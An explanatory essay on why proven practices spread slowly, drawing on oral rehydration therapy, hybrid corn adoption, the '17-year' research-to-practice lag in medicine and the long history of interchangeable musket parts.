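# Why Good Practices Spread Slowly: The Gap Between Knowing How and Doing It

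## What does it mean for a good practice to spread slowly?

Oral rehydration salts (ORS) are a mixture of sugar and salts that a parent can dissolve in clean water at home and give to a child with diarrhoea. The drink replaces the water and salts the child is losing. A course costs about 50 US cents, according to Our World in Data's *Oral rehydration therapy*. Diarrhoea still kills nearly 500,000 children a year, and ORS could save almost all of them. Most health workers in developing countries know that ORS is the right treatment, but nearly half of all cases worldwide go without it.

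Those figures come from Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues (2024), in *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?*, who ran an experiment on more than 2,000 health care providers in 253 Indian towns. They sent actors, unannounced, to describe a two-year-old at home with diarrhoea. When the actor voiced no preference about treatment, 28% of providers gave or prescribed ORS, compared with 55% when the actor expressed a preference for it. The providers believed only 18% of their patients wanted ORS, but in household surveys patients preferred it to any other treatment.

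The know-do gap is the difference between what people or organisations know to be good practice and what they do. The World Health Organization (WHO) described it in its 2004 *World Report on Knowledge for Better Health* as a gulf "between scientific potential and health realization". *Bridging the implementation gap between knowledge and action for health* (Haines, Kuruvilla and Borchert, 2004) found widespread failure to use proven, cost-effective treatments in rich countries as well as poor ones.

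Measuring the know-do gap requires testing what people know and observing what the same people do. Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015), in *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care*, interviewed 340 practitioners in rural Bihar about an imaginary sick child, and also sent them actors with the same story. For the diarrhoea case, 20.9% prescribed potentially harmful drugs in the interviews, and 71.9% did so with the actors. That is a large gap, but the practitioners also did badly in the interviews. Four-fifths had no medical degree, and only 3.5% proposed the fully correct treatment, ORS without unnecessary drugs. Another 68.8% proposed ORS together with drugs the child did not need. So most had heard of ORS, but few knew to leave out the other drugs. This is a lack of knowledge, which calls for a different remedy from a failure to act on knowledge.

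Tuberculosis studies allow a cleaner comparison between what providers know and what they do. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* covers studies that tested the same providers on the same case in interviews and in practice. The share who chose a chest X-ray or sputum test was 47 percentage points higher in interviews than in practice in China, and 62 points higher in Delhi.

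The gap also does not close by itself. Mohanan, who worked on both Indian diarrhoea studies, told the Sanford School of Public Policy that the gap for ORS was almost the same as in studies from nearly 15 years earlier.

### Where the time goes

In *Five ways to bridge the ‘know–do’ continuum in global health*, Sarker, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) object to picturing a single divide between knowing and doing. The history of ORS supports their objection. A practice can be delayed at discovery, proof, awareness, the decision to adopt, correct use or continued use, and ORS was delayed at every one of these stages.

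Reynolds's *Salt, Sugar, Water, Zinc* recounts how rehydration for cholera was discovered more than once. In 1832 the Scottish physician Thomas Latta ran salt water into the veins of dying cholera patients, and a few recovered. Latta was dead by the end of 1833, the epidemic faded, and when cholera returned in 1848 the doctors at his old hospital went back to bleeding patients. In 1952–53 Hemendra Chatterjee, a doctor from West Bengal, gave 186 cholera patients a solution of glucose and salt by mouth, and 153 of them also needed an enema. All 186 survived, and *The Lancet* printed the results, but nobody followed them up. Chatterjee had left out the most dehydrated patients and had also used herbs, and no scientist could yet explain why sugar should help.

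In Manila in 1962, the US Navy researcher Robert Phillips saw in two cholera patients that glucose slowed the loss of salts. A trial in 30 patients followed within months, but the solution was far too concentrated, and five of them died. Phillips concealed the results. About four years later Norbert Hirschhorn, a doctor at the Cholera Research Laboratory in Dacca, persuaded Phillips to show him the data and spotted the mistake. Hirschhorn then ran a study in eight patients with a solution that matched the concentration of blood, and it worked. In 1968 David Nalin and Richard Cash showed that drinking such a solution could replace more than three-quarters of the intravenous fluid that patients with severe cholera otherwise needed. In 1971 Dilip Mahalanabis gave the drink to refugees from the Bangladesh war, and deaths fell from about 30% of cases to 3.6%. The drop was hard to dismiss, even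 though it came from a before-and-after comparison in an emergency, with no control group.

Awareness depended partly on official bodies. The WHO's diarrhoeal disease group recommended a worldwide programme in 1978. According to Think Global Health, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention added oral rehydration solution (ORS) to its recommendations only in 1992, after American sceptics had dismissed it for years as a treatment for poor countries.

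The next stage is adoption, in which a person or organisation decides to use a method and then actually uses it. The Indian providers who know about ORS but hand over an antibiotic have stalled at this stage. So had a North African doctor who asked UNICEF's researchers in 1987 how anyone could send a family home with a packet of salts after they had travelled 50 kilometres.

People can adopt oral rehydration solution (ORS) and still use it incorrectly. Someone who mixes a drink with too much salt and sugar at home repeats the Manila error. People can also stop using ORS after they start. *Prevalence and Treatment of Diarrhea Among Children in India, 2016-2021* reports that ORS treatment rose nationally over those five years but fell by more than about 2.5 percentage points in 185 districts, including 89 where it fell by about 10 points or more.

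Small losses at each step between research and treatment compound. Scott and Glasziou (2012), in *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine*, describe a "leaky pipe" of seven steps, from a clinician's awareness of the research to a patient's sticking with the treatment. If four in five cases make it through each step, about 21% (0.8⁷) make it through all seven.

An adoption lag is the time between a stated starting point and a stated level of use. The history of ORS shows why both need to be stated, since the lag can differ by more than a century depending on whether we count from Latta, Chatterjee or the 1968 trial. The often-quoted figure of 17 years from medical research to practice has the same problem.

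### Knowing that it works and being able to do it

Somebody can accept the evidence, decide to act on it and still lack the skill. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy, used the term tacit knowledge for skill that its owner cannot put fully into words. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). The standard example, from his earlier *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A rider who begins to tip steers towards the side of the fall. For a given tilt, the curvature of the path is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and memorising it does not teach anyone to balance.

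ORS also takes a little hands-on learning. Community health workers in Bangladesh taught mothers to mix it from a three-finger pinch of salt and a scoop of sugar in a half-litre container. A leaflet can give that recipe, but a mother learns how much salt makes a pinch by handling the salt. The surgeon and writer Atul Gawande, in a passage quoted in Adjacent Possible's *The Simple Cure*, judged that having villagers make the drink themselves while a trainer watched did far more than advertisements or videos. This is his opinion of the campaign, not a trial result. But BRAC, which ran the campaign, clearly believed something similar, since it sent people door to door until they had reached over twelve million families.

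Tacit knowledge spreads only as fast as the people who have it can teach others in person, which takes a lot of time. Written knowledge can spread faster because a printer can supply a million readers nearly as easily as a thousand.

### Why some methods spread faster than others

Diffusion is the spread of a method through a population of possible users over time. The American sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* first appeared in 1962, traced much of the variation in the speed of diffusion to five attributes of the method. TheoryHub's *Diffusion of Innovations* stresses that what matters is how possible users perceive these attributes. They may therefore rate an excellent method poorly.

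The first attribute is relative advantage, meaning whether people think the new method is better than the one it replaces. Around 1980, ORS cost less than 50 cents a patient and intravenous treatment more than five dollars. Compatibility is the fit with people's values, past experience and needs. The Open University gives the example of contraception, whose spread depends heavily on a community's religious beliefs. Complexity, the difficulty of understanding and using the method, slows adoption. ORS, which patients can drink from a cup, is simpler to use than a drip, which requires sterile needles, tubing and trained staff. Trialability is the chance to experiment on a small scale. A farmer can sow a new seed in one field and keep the old seed in the rest, but a hospital can't easily try out part of a new building. Observability is how easily people can see the result. ORS does poorly here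 because it keeps the child alive without stopping the diarrhoea, so a parent who expects it to stop may well conclude that the medicine has failed.

Rogers's list gives no weights, so it is better for explaining a slow case afterwards than for predicting one. Measurement can overturn the obvious explanation. Wagner and colleagues estimate that the mistaken belief that patients don't want ORS explains 42% of the underprescribing in India, while empty shelves explain 6% and profit only 5%, even though antibiotics earn a provider nearly twice the profit of ORS. These three factors leave nearly half of the underprescribing unexplained.

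How a practice spreads may also depend on whether individuals or organisations adopt it. Van de Ven (1991), in *The Process of Adopting Innovations in Organizations*, found extensive support for Rogers's account where individuals decide, as farmers do, but mixed results for organisations. In one British hospital project, the doctors on the design team barely took part until they realised, very late, that the new building would change their working conditions. Their objections then forced structural alterations that no property of the design alone would have predicted.

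### The S-curve

Plot the share of possible users who have adopted a method against time, and the usual result is an S-curve: slow growth, then fast growth, then slow growth again near a ceiling. One common explanation is that people take up a method after seeing or hearing about it from someone who already uses it. At the start there are few users to learn from, and at the end there are few non-users left to persuade. Economists have fitted such curves since the classic studies of hybrid corn in the United States, generally with the logistic formula:

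share = K / (1 + e^-(a + bt))

Here t is time in years, and K is the ceiling, the share that will eventually adopt the method. K may be well below 100% if the method doesn't suit everyone. a sets how far adoption has progressed toward the ceiling at year zero, and b sets how fast it spreads. Adoption reaches half the ceiling when a + bt = 0, at t = −a/b.

The time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling depends only on b. If p is the share as a fraction of K, the formula rearranges to ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bt. The left side rises from ln(1/9), about −2.2, at p = 0.1 to ln(9), about 2.2, at p = 0.9, so bt has to grow by 4.4, which takes 4.4/b years. The table gives this time for two speeds, with adoption starting at 1% of the ceiling in both cases (a = −4.6).

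| Level of use | b = 0.44 | b = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the ceiling | year 5.5 | year 21.8 |
| 50% of the ceiling | year 10.4 | year 41.8 |
| 90% of the ceiling | year 15.4 | year 61.7 |
| Time from 10% to 90% | 10 years | 40 years |

Even the fast curve rises slowly at first. Growth per year is b × share × (1 − share/K), so with b = 0.44 and a ceiling (K) of 100%, a method gains less than half a percentage point a year when 1% of people use it and 11 points a year when 50% do. An official who reviews the programme after two years finds 2.4% of people using the method and may reasonably want to cancel the programme.

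Worse, the ceiling is hard to estimate from early figures. Suppose two methods both start at 1% of the population with b = 0.44, but one has a ceiling of 100% and the other 10%. After three years they stand at 3.6% and 2.9%, a difference that a survey of 500 people could not reliably detect. After fifteen years they stand at 88% and 9.9%. Anyone who says in year three that a method has failed, or that it just needs more time, is mostly guessing. The logistic curve also never falls, so it cannot describe the Indian districts where ORS treatment declined.

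### Error, cost and good reasons

Slow spread doesn't show that anyone did anything wrong. A delay can come from error, cost or good reasons, and the right response depends on how much each contributed. Providers who misjudge what parents want are making an error, and better information might correct it. Visiting twelve million families cost money, which somebody had to decide to spend. Good reasons are harder to recognise afterwards, once the outcome is known. Phillips returned to Manila after a week away to learn that five of the 30 patients in the trial had died, and given what he knew in 1962, it was sensible not to try again. Hiding the data was harder to defend, because it kept other researchers from learning the concentration of the solution, the one fact they could have used to work out what to change.

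## How long are adoption lags, and how are they measured?

The classic measurements of adoption lags come from studies of hybrid corn in the United States. Breeders produce hybrid seed by crossing inbred lines, and farmers have to buy new seed every year. Before hybrids, farmers planted open-pollinated corn, whose seed they could save from the last harvest. In 1942 the Iowa Agricultural Experiment Station funded a study of the switch by the sociologist Bryce Ryan. His assistant, Neal Gross, had the job of interviewing 300 farmers in two communities, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*.

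*Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* (Ryan and Gross) reports that the new seed left the experimental stage in about 1927 and that practically every Iowa farmer was using it a little over ten years later. Some farmers began ten years or more before others. Farmers usually first heard of the seed from salesmen, but it was mainly their neighbours who persuaded them to try it. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) points out that almost no farmer planted all his corn land with hybrids the first time. Each farmer therefore has at least three adoption dates: when he heard of the seed, when he first planted it, and when he planted all his corn land with it. A lag measured to the first trial plot is shorter than one measured to the whole farm.

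The starting point is just as hard to define. Iowa State University dates the end of adoption to 1942, about 13 years after hybrid corn's commercial release. But Sutch (2011), in *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers' Adoption*, dates the first sale to 1925, which makes the lag 17 years. The lag is 24 years if we count from 1918, when Donald Jones proposed a way of crossing that made the seed practical to produce. It is 34 years if we count from 1908, when, according to Griliches's dissertation, also called *Hybrid Corn*, George Shull first suggested crossing pure inbred lines.

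### Start, speed and ceiling

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to the share of corn land planted with hybrids, first by state and then by smaller crop-reporting districts. This let him describe each place with three numbers: when use took off, how fast it rose and where it levelled off. He then tried to explain each number in terms of profit.

He dated the start of adoption in an area to the year it first planted 10% of its corn land with hybrids. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Most of the southern delay was due to late supply rather than farmers' slowness to recognise good seed. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, partly because growing seasons differ in length, and good hybrids for the South only began to appear in the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first to the places where they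 could sell the most. They tended to arrive earlier in areas that grew corn more densely, with a rank correlation of 0.7, or 0.9 leaving out the Southeast.

In the logistic formula, b measures the speed of adoption. At b = 1, use climbs from 12% to 88% in four years, and at b = 0.5 it takes eight. Farmers switched fastest in and around Iowa and slowest in parts of the Southeast and the Mississippi Delta. Griliches assumed that hybrids yielded 15 to 20% more than the old corn nearly everywhere, so better land gained more bushels. On land that gave 50 bushels an acre, a farmer gained 7.5 to 10 bushels, and on land that gave 20, only 3 or 4. A bigger gain is worth more and takes fewer seasons to notice.

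The share of land eventually planted with hybrids also depended on how profitable they were. By 1959 farmers in most of the Corn Belt planted close to 100% of their corn land with hybrids. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where yields were low and erratic, the share settled at roughly 30 to 60%. Hybrids were profitable there only on the better or irrigated land, so a farmer on dry land who never switched wasn't late to adopt them.

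Griliches was less sure that he had separated the effect of profit from other influences. Standard-of-living indexes didn't help him explain the differences between states, but he conceded that poor people and poor corn were "very closely correlated" in the United States. He also thought that education and personality might well determine which farmer in a district adopts first, the question that interested Ryan and Gross.

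Sutch thinks Griliches measured the lag from too early a date. The sources Griliches cited for the 15 to 20% advantage date from 1940 to 1952, and none covers 1932 to 1936, when the first farmers adopted hybrids. In Sutch's account, hybrids had no clear economic advantage when farmers planted in 1936. Early buyers were responding to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture under Henry A. Wallace, who had founded the largest hybrid seed company. Then the drought of 1936 showed that one experimental hybrid withstood dry weather well. Sales rose, and the seed companies used the revenue to breed varieties that also did better in normal years.

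Sutch's complaint about the sources is reasonable, but it is harder to establish how many farmers the campaign persuaded. If he is right, a farmer who held out until 1937 had no obvious reason to switch sooner. The seed also kept improving as it spread, so late adopters bought a better product than early adopters had. When researchers grew 41 varieties from different years side by side in 1989 and 1990, yields rose by an average of 1.16 bushels an acre for each year of introduction.

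### Lags between countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, estimates adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lags varied widely across technologies and countries, and were shorter for newer technologies. Comin and Hobijn estimate that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

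The 45 years run from a technology's invention to when a country begins to use it. They leave out the time the technology then takes to spread within the country, which is what Griliches measured.

Lags may have shortened less than the averages suggest. Data that end 20 years after an invention cannot contain a lag of more than 20 years, so if some countries have yet to adopt a recent technology, an average over those that have will understate the lag. This probably doesn't explain the whole trend, but it makes the averages for the newest technologies the least reliable.

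### Where the 17 years come from

The most famous lag is in medicine, where researchers often write that evidence takes 17 years to reach practice. They usually cite *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (Balas and Boren, 2000).

Balas and Boren took nine medical procedures, each with a landmark trial and a later figure for the share of eligible patients who received it. They divided each procedure's level of use by the number of years since its trial, and the average was 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, use would grow from zero to 50% in 50/3.2 = 15.6 years. From other studies, they took a minimum of 6.3 years for evidence to reach reviews, papers and textbooks. Subtracting that from 15.6 left 9.3 years for the evidence to get from those sources into practice. The full 17 years also include the steps between submitting a paper to a journal and its publication.

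The table reconstructs the calculation, using the year of each source Balas and Boren cite as the year of the reported use. The last column gives the time each procedure would need to reach 50% use at its own rate of adoption.

| Procedure | Landmark trial | Reported use | Points a year | Years to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination | 1968 | 55% (1997) | 1.9 | 26.4 |
| Clot-dissolving drugs | 1971 | 20% (1989) | 1.1 | 45.0 |
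| Pneumococcal vaccination | 1977 | 35.6% (1997) | 1.8 | 28.1 |
| Diabetic eye exam | 1981 | 38.4% (1997) | 2.4 | 20.8 |
| Beta blockers after a heart attack | 1982 | 61.9% (1997) | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Mammography | 1982 | 70.4% (1997) | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Cholesterol screening | 1984 | 65% (1995) | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| Test for hidden blood in stool | 1986 | 17% (1992) | 2.8 | 17.6 |
| Diabetic foot care | 1993 | 20% (1998) | 4.0 | 12.5 |

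The fourth column does average 3.2, and dividing 50 by that pace gives 15.6 years. But the times in the last column average 20.2 years, because the slowest procedures pull that average up. The times range from 8.5 to 45 years, so neither figure is a good guide to the whole set.

The straight line is also a problem, because use tends to follow an S-curve. Diabetic foot care had reached 20% of patients five years after the trial. A straight line has it reaching half of patients after 12.5 years, while a logistic curve that starts at 1% and heads for 100% has it reaching half after about 7. The same change cuts the estimate for clot-dissolving drugs from 45 years to about 26. Balas and Boren also list the foot-care trial under 1993, but the paper they cite for it came out in 1989. Correcting that date raises the 15.6-year estimate to about 16.7 years.

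These problems matter because readers have not treated the figure as a rough one. Balas and Boren questioned whether 50% use should count as success. But the National Academies' *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), an influential report on American health care, cited them for a lag of "about 15 to 20 years" between the discovery of better treatments and routine use. Balas and Boren had counted from the landmark trial, which can come long after the discovery, as it did for oral rehydration.

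In *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) report that other papers had cited Balas and Boren 2,237 times by April 2025. They reviewed 135 of the citing articles from 2024 and early 2025. Of these, 77 referred to the 17-year gap, and another 28 cited Balas and Boren to show that putting research into practice takes too long.

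### What the critics found

Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, searched for every study that measured delays in health research. They found 23 papers, few of them comparable. Some researchers had measured from ethical approval, others from a patent or a first publication. Their endpoints included publication, a guideline and the date a drug went on sale. Only one study, Balas and Boren's, measured the time until doctors used the treatment.

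Two other estimates also came to 17 years. Grant and colleagues traced five advances in the care of newborns back through four generations of cited papers, which spanned 17 years for three of the advances. Wratschko gave 17 years as the upper limit for the time from discovering a drug to selling it. Morris and colleagues suspect that the estimates agree partly because citation indexes and people's memories cover a limited period, so researchers miss the longest lags and get similar averages.

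An error in estimating the lag can affect spending decisions. Morris and colleagues give the example of British research on heart disease. Assuming a lag of 17 years, the health benefits alone gave an annual return of 9% on the money spent. With a lag of 10 years the return was 13%, and with 25 years it was 6%.

One of Morris and colleagues' criticisms, that the total should run from 17 to 23 years, doesn't hold up. They reach that range because Balas and Boren used 6.3 years for evidence to reach reviews and textbooks, while a study Balas and Boren drew on gave 6 to 13. But Balas and Boren got the 9.3 years for the last stage by subtracting 6.3 from 15.6, so if reviews and textbooks took 13 years, the last stage would shrink to 2.6 years and the total would stay the same.

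Thomson and colleagues add that evidence from 2000 predates smartphones, social media and most of today's specialists in putting research into practice. They also note that nobody has established how fast adoption should be, which depends on when delay is worthwhile. The age of the evidence is a fair reason to measure the lag again, and a team at the US National Cancer Institute had already done so.

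### The same practice, timed twice

In *Revisiting time to translation*, Khan, Chambers and Neta (2021) counted the years from a landmark study to 50% use for each of five practices for preventing cancer or catching it early. They used recorded levels of use instead of assuming that use grew in a straight line.

| Practice | Landmark study | 50% use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' advice to quit smoking | 1979 | 1992 | 13 years |
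| Vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV) | 2002 | 2016 | 14 years |
| HPV test alongside a Pap smear | 1999 | 2013 | 14 years |
| Colorectal cancer screening | 1993 | 2008 | 15 years |
| Mammography | 1971 | 1992 | 21 years |

The average lag is about 15 years, which Khan and colleagues call a marginal improvement on 17. But they measure from publication, and Balas and Boren's estimate from that same point is 15.6 years, so there is almost no improvement. This gives little support to the idea that modern communications have made the old estimate obsolete, though the samples are tiny and the practices differ, so it doesn't prove that nothing changed.

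Both studies measure the lag for mammography, but from different starting dates. Khan and colleagues start in 1971, with the first results of a New York trial. Balas and Boren start in 1982, with a paper by largely the same researchers on the effects after 10 to 14 years. Both put the end of the lag in the early 1990s, so starting in 1971 gives a lag of 21 years and starting in 1982 gives about 11. Either date is defensible, because a doctor in 1975 had encouraging results from one trial, but a cautious doctor might reasonably have waited for the longer follow-up.

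The end points are just as uncertain. The first national figure on advice to quit smoking, from 1992, was already 51.2%, so the true lag from the 1979 study could be much shorter than 13 years. The colorectal study tested a check for hidden blood in stool, but the 2008 figure also counts people who had a colonoscopy or a sigmoidoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bowel. National averages also hide large differences between groups. Non-Hispanic white Americans reached 50% for colorectal screening in 2005, Black Americans in 2008 and Hispanic Americans in 2018, which gives lags of 12, 15 and 25 years.

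Measured lags are longer when researchers start counting from an earlier stage. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take*, counted from when an intervention had been defined and chosen for testing to the start of its national roll-out in Britain. A service that treats schizophrenia early took 18 years, the blood pressure drug amlodipine 23, and cognitive behavioural therapy for depression 49. For smoking, they counted from the first evidence linking it to ill health, and found a lag of 26 years to a ban on television advertising and 54 to a widespread advertising ban. They admit that their choice of starting point is "to some extent arbitrary".

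### Which delays get counted

Researchers can only time a practice's spread if somebody recorded its use. Balas and Boren chose procedures that had both trial evidence and national figures. This may have favored slow ones, because health officials probably keep the closest watch on services they think too few people receive. Khan and colleagues wanted to include cancer treatments, but new evidence kept changing the guidelines before they could track how many doctors followed them. Excluding these treatments may have removed some of the fastest changes in medicine. The researchers also left out lung cancer screening, because its guidelines were recent and fewer than 5% of eligible people seemed to be getting it. That may have made the average lag look shorter. A practice that never reaches 50% use has no lag by this definition, so it can't be counted in the average.

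Some practices spread within a few years. Clinics used to spend weeks or months preparing patients with HIV before starting them on drugs. In 2015 and 2016, several studies showed that clinics could begin treatment almost at once, and the World Health Organization recommended this in July 2017. *So what* (Brownson, Iwelunmor and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2018 the vast majority of patients in the African settings where HIV is most common were starting treatment within days of diagnosis. The change took about three years and required little more than using existing drugs differently. Brownson and colleagues chose this case as a success story, so it is no more typical than the mammography example.

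Even a quick adoption can come to be seen as slow. Ryan and Gross called the spread of hybrid corn "extremely rapid and complete" compared with that of many other scientifically approved practices. But according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Bryce Ryan and Neal C. Gross* (2016), university administrators worried about how slowly farmers were adopting the seed, and Ryan proposed his study in response.

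Researchers would get a fairer sample by listing treatments before anyone knows which ones will be adopted. For example, they could follow every treatment that succeeded in a large trial in a given year, including those that later trials overturned and those that nobody took up.

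## Why did interchangeable parts take more than a century?

The lag was much longer for interchangeable parts, which are parts so alike that any of them will fit any product of the same model, than for the practices in farming and medicine. In 1723 a French armourer, Guillaume Deschamps, took apart 50 musket locks and recombined the pieces into 50 working locks. The US government's armory at Springfield, Massachusetts, came close to that standard in ordinary production only in about 1849, and many private manufacturers took decades longer. Interchangeable muskets had an obvious appeal, because an army could replace a broken part with a spare instead of needing a gunsmith to file a new one until it fitted.

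The lock is the musket's firing mechanism, with about 20 parts mounted on a flat lockplate. A spring turns a part called the tumbler, which swings a flint against a piece of steel to make a spark. A catch, the sear, holds the tumbler back until the soldier pulls the trigger. A small bracket, the bridle, keeps the tumbler and sear in position.

### What interchangeability demands

A pin that has to turn in a hole might jam if the gap is less than 0.02 mm and wobble if it is more than 0.10 mm. A gunsmith making a single lock can drill the hole at 5.8 mm or 6.2 mm, because only the gap matters and he then files the pin until the gap is right.

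Now suppose that any pin must work in any hole. The largest pin has to turn in the smallest hole, and the smallest pin must not wobble in the largest hole. The two parts therefore have to share the room between the smallest and largest gaps:

hole tolerance + pin tolerance = 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 mm

If the hole and the pin each get half of the allowed variation, the holes can run from 6.00 to 6.04 mm and the pins from 5.94 to 5.98 mm. The factory's hole can therefore vary by only 0.04 mm, a tenth of the 0.4 mm the gunsmith had. Longer chains of parts are harder still, because the errors add up. If ten parts sit in a row and their total length can vary by 0.2 mm, each part can vary by only 0.02 mm.

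Those last two numbers match an estimate for a real weapon, the breech-loading rifle that the American inventor John Hall designed in 1811. In the popular history *Precision*, Brand quotes the writer Simon Winchester as saying that Hall's lock needed a tolerance of about a fifth of a millimetre to work, and a fiftieth of a millimetre for its parts to be interchangeable. Hall's workers checked parts against steel gauges instead of measuring them, so these figures are probably modern estimates.

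There is better evidence for how much parts could vary in locks that worked. *Conservative Innovators and Military Small Arms* (Malone, Raber and colleagues, 1989), a history of the Springfield Armory, describes an army inspection in 1828 of 100 muskets made there in 1819 and 1820. The inspectors measured about 280 dimensions on every lock. For each dimension of the tumbler, the largest and smallest examples differed by 0.03 inch (0.76 mm) on average. Yet all the locks but one worked, because each part only had to fit the neighbouring parts in its own lock. The inspectors then took five locks apart and tried each part in the other four, making 20 swaps for each kind of part.

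| Part | Swaps that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Pan (holds the priming powder) | 0 |
| Hammer | 3 |
| Sear spring | 4 |
| Bridle | 6 |
| Tumbler | 10 |
| Sear | 14 |
| Mainspring | 14 |

Only 51 of the 140 swaps (36%) worked. Robert Gordon, a historian who co-wrote the Springfield study, later measured five of the same dimensions on tumblers from 1830 and 1839. All fell within the ranges from 1828, which suggests that the inspectors had measured accurately.

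British locks had the same problem a generation later. In *The Development, Technology and Application of Mechanised Manufacture*, Smithurst (2020) measured screw-hole positions on lockplates that several contractors had made for the army's Enfield rifle in 1855 and 1856. Every lock had passed inspection, but the holes varied so much that Smithurst judged one maker's bridle could not have fitted another maker's plate.

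### The French attempts

By 1727 Deschamps had made 660 locks that army inspectors judged interchangeable. Each cost five times the usual price, according to The Open University's *Muskets and mass production*. Deschamps promised that a larger factory would bring the cost down to a twentieth of the usual price, but nobody built one. Jean-Florent de Vallière, the artillery officer who supervised the trial, thought interchangeable parts superfluous, impractical and expensive. They were expensive because making every part match a gauge took longer than the ordinary method, in which locksmiths made parts in quantity, picked out a set that nearly fitted and filed them to fit.

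From the 1760s another artillery officer, Jean-Baptiste de Gribeauval, changed how cannonballs were checked. Inspectors had long passed each ball through a ring as wide as the cannon's barrel to make sure it wasn't too big, but they judged by eye whether it was too small. Gribeauval's officers added a slightly narrower ring that the ball must not pass through. Together the two rings, now called a go/no-go gauge, set a tolerance that inspectors could apply without using judgment. *Engineering the Revolution*, a London Review of Books review of Ken Alder's history of French arms-making, describes tolerance as an idea that was new at the time and took power away from craftsmen and from inspectors who might be their friends.

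Gribeauval also backed Honoré Blanc, a gunsmith who worked in the dungeon of the Château de Vincennes partly for his own safety. In July 1785 Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister to France, visited him. Blanc laid out the parts of 50 musket locks, and Jefferson put several together from pieces he picked at random. "They fitted in the most perfect manner," he wrote to John Jay, the American secretary for foreign affairs. Jefferson also reported that Blanc had finished only the lock and had yet to apply his method to the barrel and stock. Blanc thought he could sell the musket for two livres less than the common price, but he needed two or three years before he could supply any quantity.

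According to Alder's account, as the London Review of Books summarises it, the revolutionary government paid for a workshop in Paris to develop machines for making interchangeable parts. That workshop failed after Robespierre fell in 1794, but Blanc set up a factory at Roanne, in central France, which was making 10,000 locks a year at the start of the 19th century. The locks still needed a lot of filing by hand and cost up to 30% more than ordinary ones. Brand repeats the more popular version, in which revolutionaries wrecked Blanc's workshop and the idea died with it.

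Roanne closed in 1807. Napoleon had put the artillery under Jean-Jacques-Basilien Gassendi, who believed that imperfect parts didn't matter if the weapon worked as a whole, and that craftsmen's skill deserved respect. Gassendi ran his own test and found that as few as 3% of Blanc's locks were interchangeable. He was hardly neutral, but even if his figure was right, most of Blanc's parts may have been close to interchangeable. If a lock passed only when all of its 20 or so parts fitted, then parts that each fitted 84% of the time would give a pass rate of about 3% (0.84²⁰). For 90% of locks to pass, each part would have to fit 99.5% of the time.

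The army never got the evidence from use that might have settled the matter, because officials didn't let Blanc mark his locks with the factory's name, and nobody in the field could tell them from ordinary ones. Gassendi's supporters then wrote the history, and the French army forgot the work. According to the engineer John Lienhard, its officers had never heard of interchangeable parts when English visitors described the American version to them around 1850.

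### From Whitney to Hall

Jefferson urged the American secretary of war, Henry Knox, to take up Blanc's method, but Knox ignored him. French officers who joined the US Army kept arguing for the method. In 1798 the War Department made uniform weapons a goal and gave a musket contract to Eli Whitney, the inventor of the cotton gin.

According to a famous story, Whitney assembled ten locks in front of the secretary of war from a pile of mixed parts. Malone and colleagues found no primary source for the story, and they report that a historian tested lock parts from Whitney muskets in one collection and found that they didn't interchange. Smithurst examined a Whitney lock at Springfield and found assembly marks, which workmen used to keep each set of hand-fitted parts together and which interchangeable parts wouldn't need.

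Even if the demonstration took place, ten locks prepared for an audience would show very little about a factory's output. In London in 1851, the revolver maker Samuel Colt took apart ten guns he had specially prepared, mixed the pieces and put the guns back together. The historian David Hounshell, whom Brand quotes, found that the parts of Colt's ordinary revolvers "did not come close to being interchangeable".

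During the War of 1812, Callender Irvine, who was in charge of army purchasing, demanded a new musket with interchangeable lock parts. Benjamin Prescott, the superintendent at Springfield, called this a "ridiculous idea". He pointed out that tools wear down, so the thousandth part won't be the same size as the first. The gunmaker Simeon North accepted a contract from Irvine for 20,000 interchangeable pistols, later cut to about 1,150. The pistols required too much handwork to produce efficiently in large numbers.

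Hall found a way to deal with tool wear. The army ordered 1,000 of his rifles in 1819 and paid for him to develop the machinery at its other armory, at Harpers Ferry, Virginia. He made 63 gauges for the rifle's dimensions, in three sets. Workers used one set while making the parts, inspectors used another to check them, and the third was a master set for when the other two disagreed. Gauges also wear, but the master set was rarely used, so it stayed accurate longer. Hall could use his gauges to detect when a tool had worn too far, so he didn't need the tools that never wore, which Prescott had thought necessary.

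James Stubblefield, who ran Harpers Ferry, regarded Hall's work as a waste of public money and got Congress to investigate. Three examiners spent three weeks in Hall's workshop and reported that he had done what gunmakers considered almost impossible. Their 1827 report is less conclusive than popular accounts suggest. Malone and colleagues point out that it states that the wooden stocks were interchangeable but only implies that the metal parts were. Surviving guns provide some evidence about the metal parts. North later made the same rifle in Connecticut, using gauges that Hall supplied, and by 1834 the two men's parts reportedly interchanged. In 1987 Gordon and a curator at Springfield found that they could swap a breech block made at Harpers Ferry in 1838 with one that North had made in 1832. This was a single test, but the parts came from factories hundreds of miles apart.

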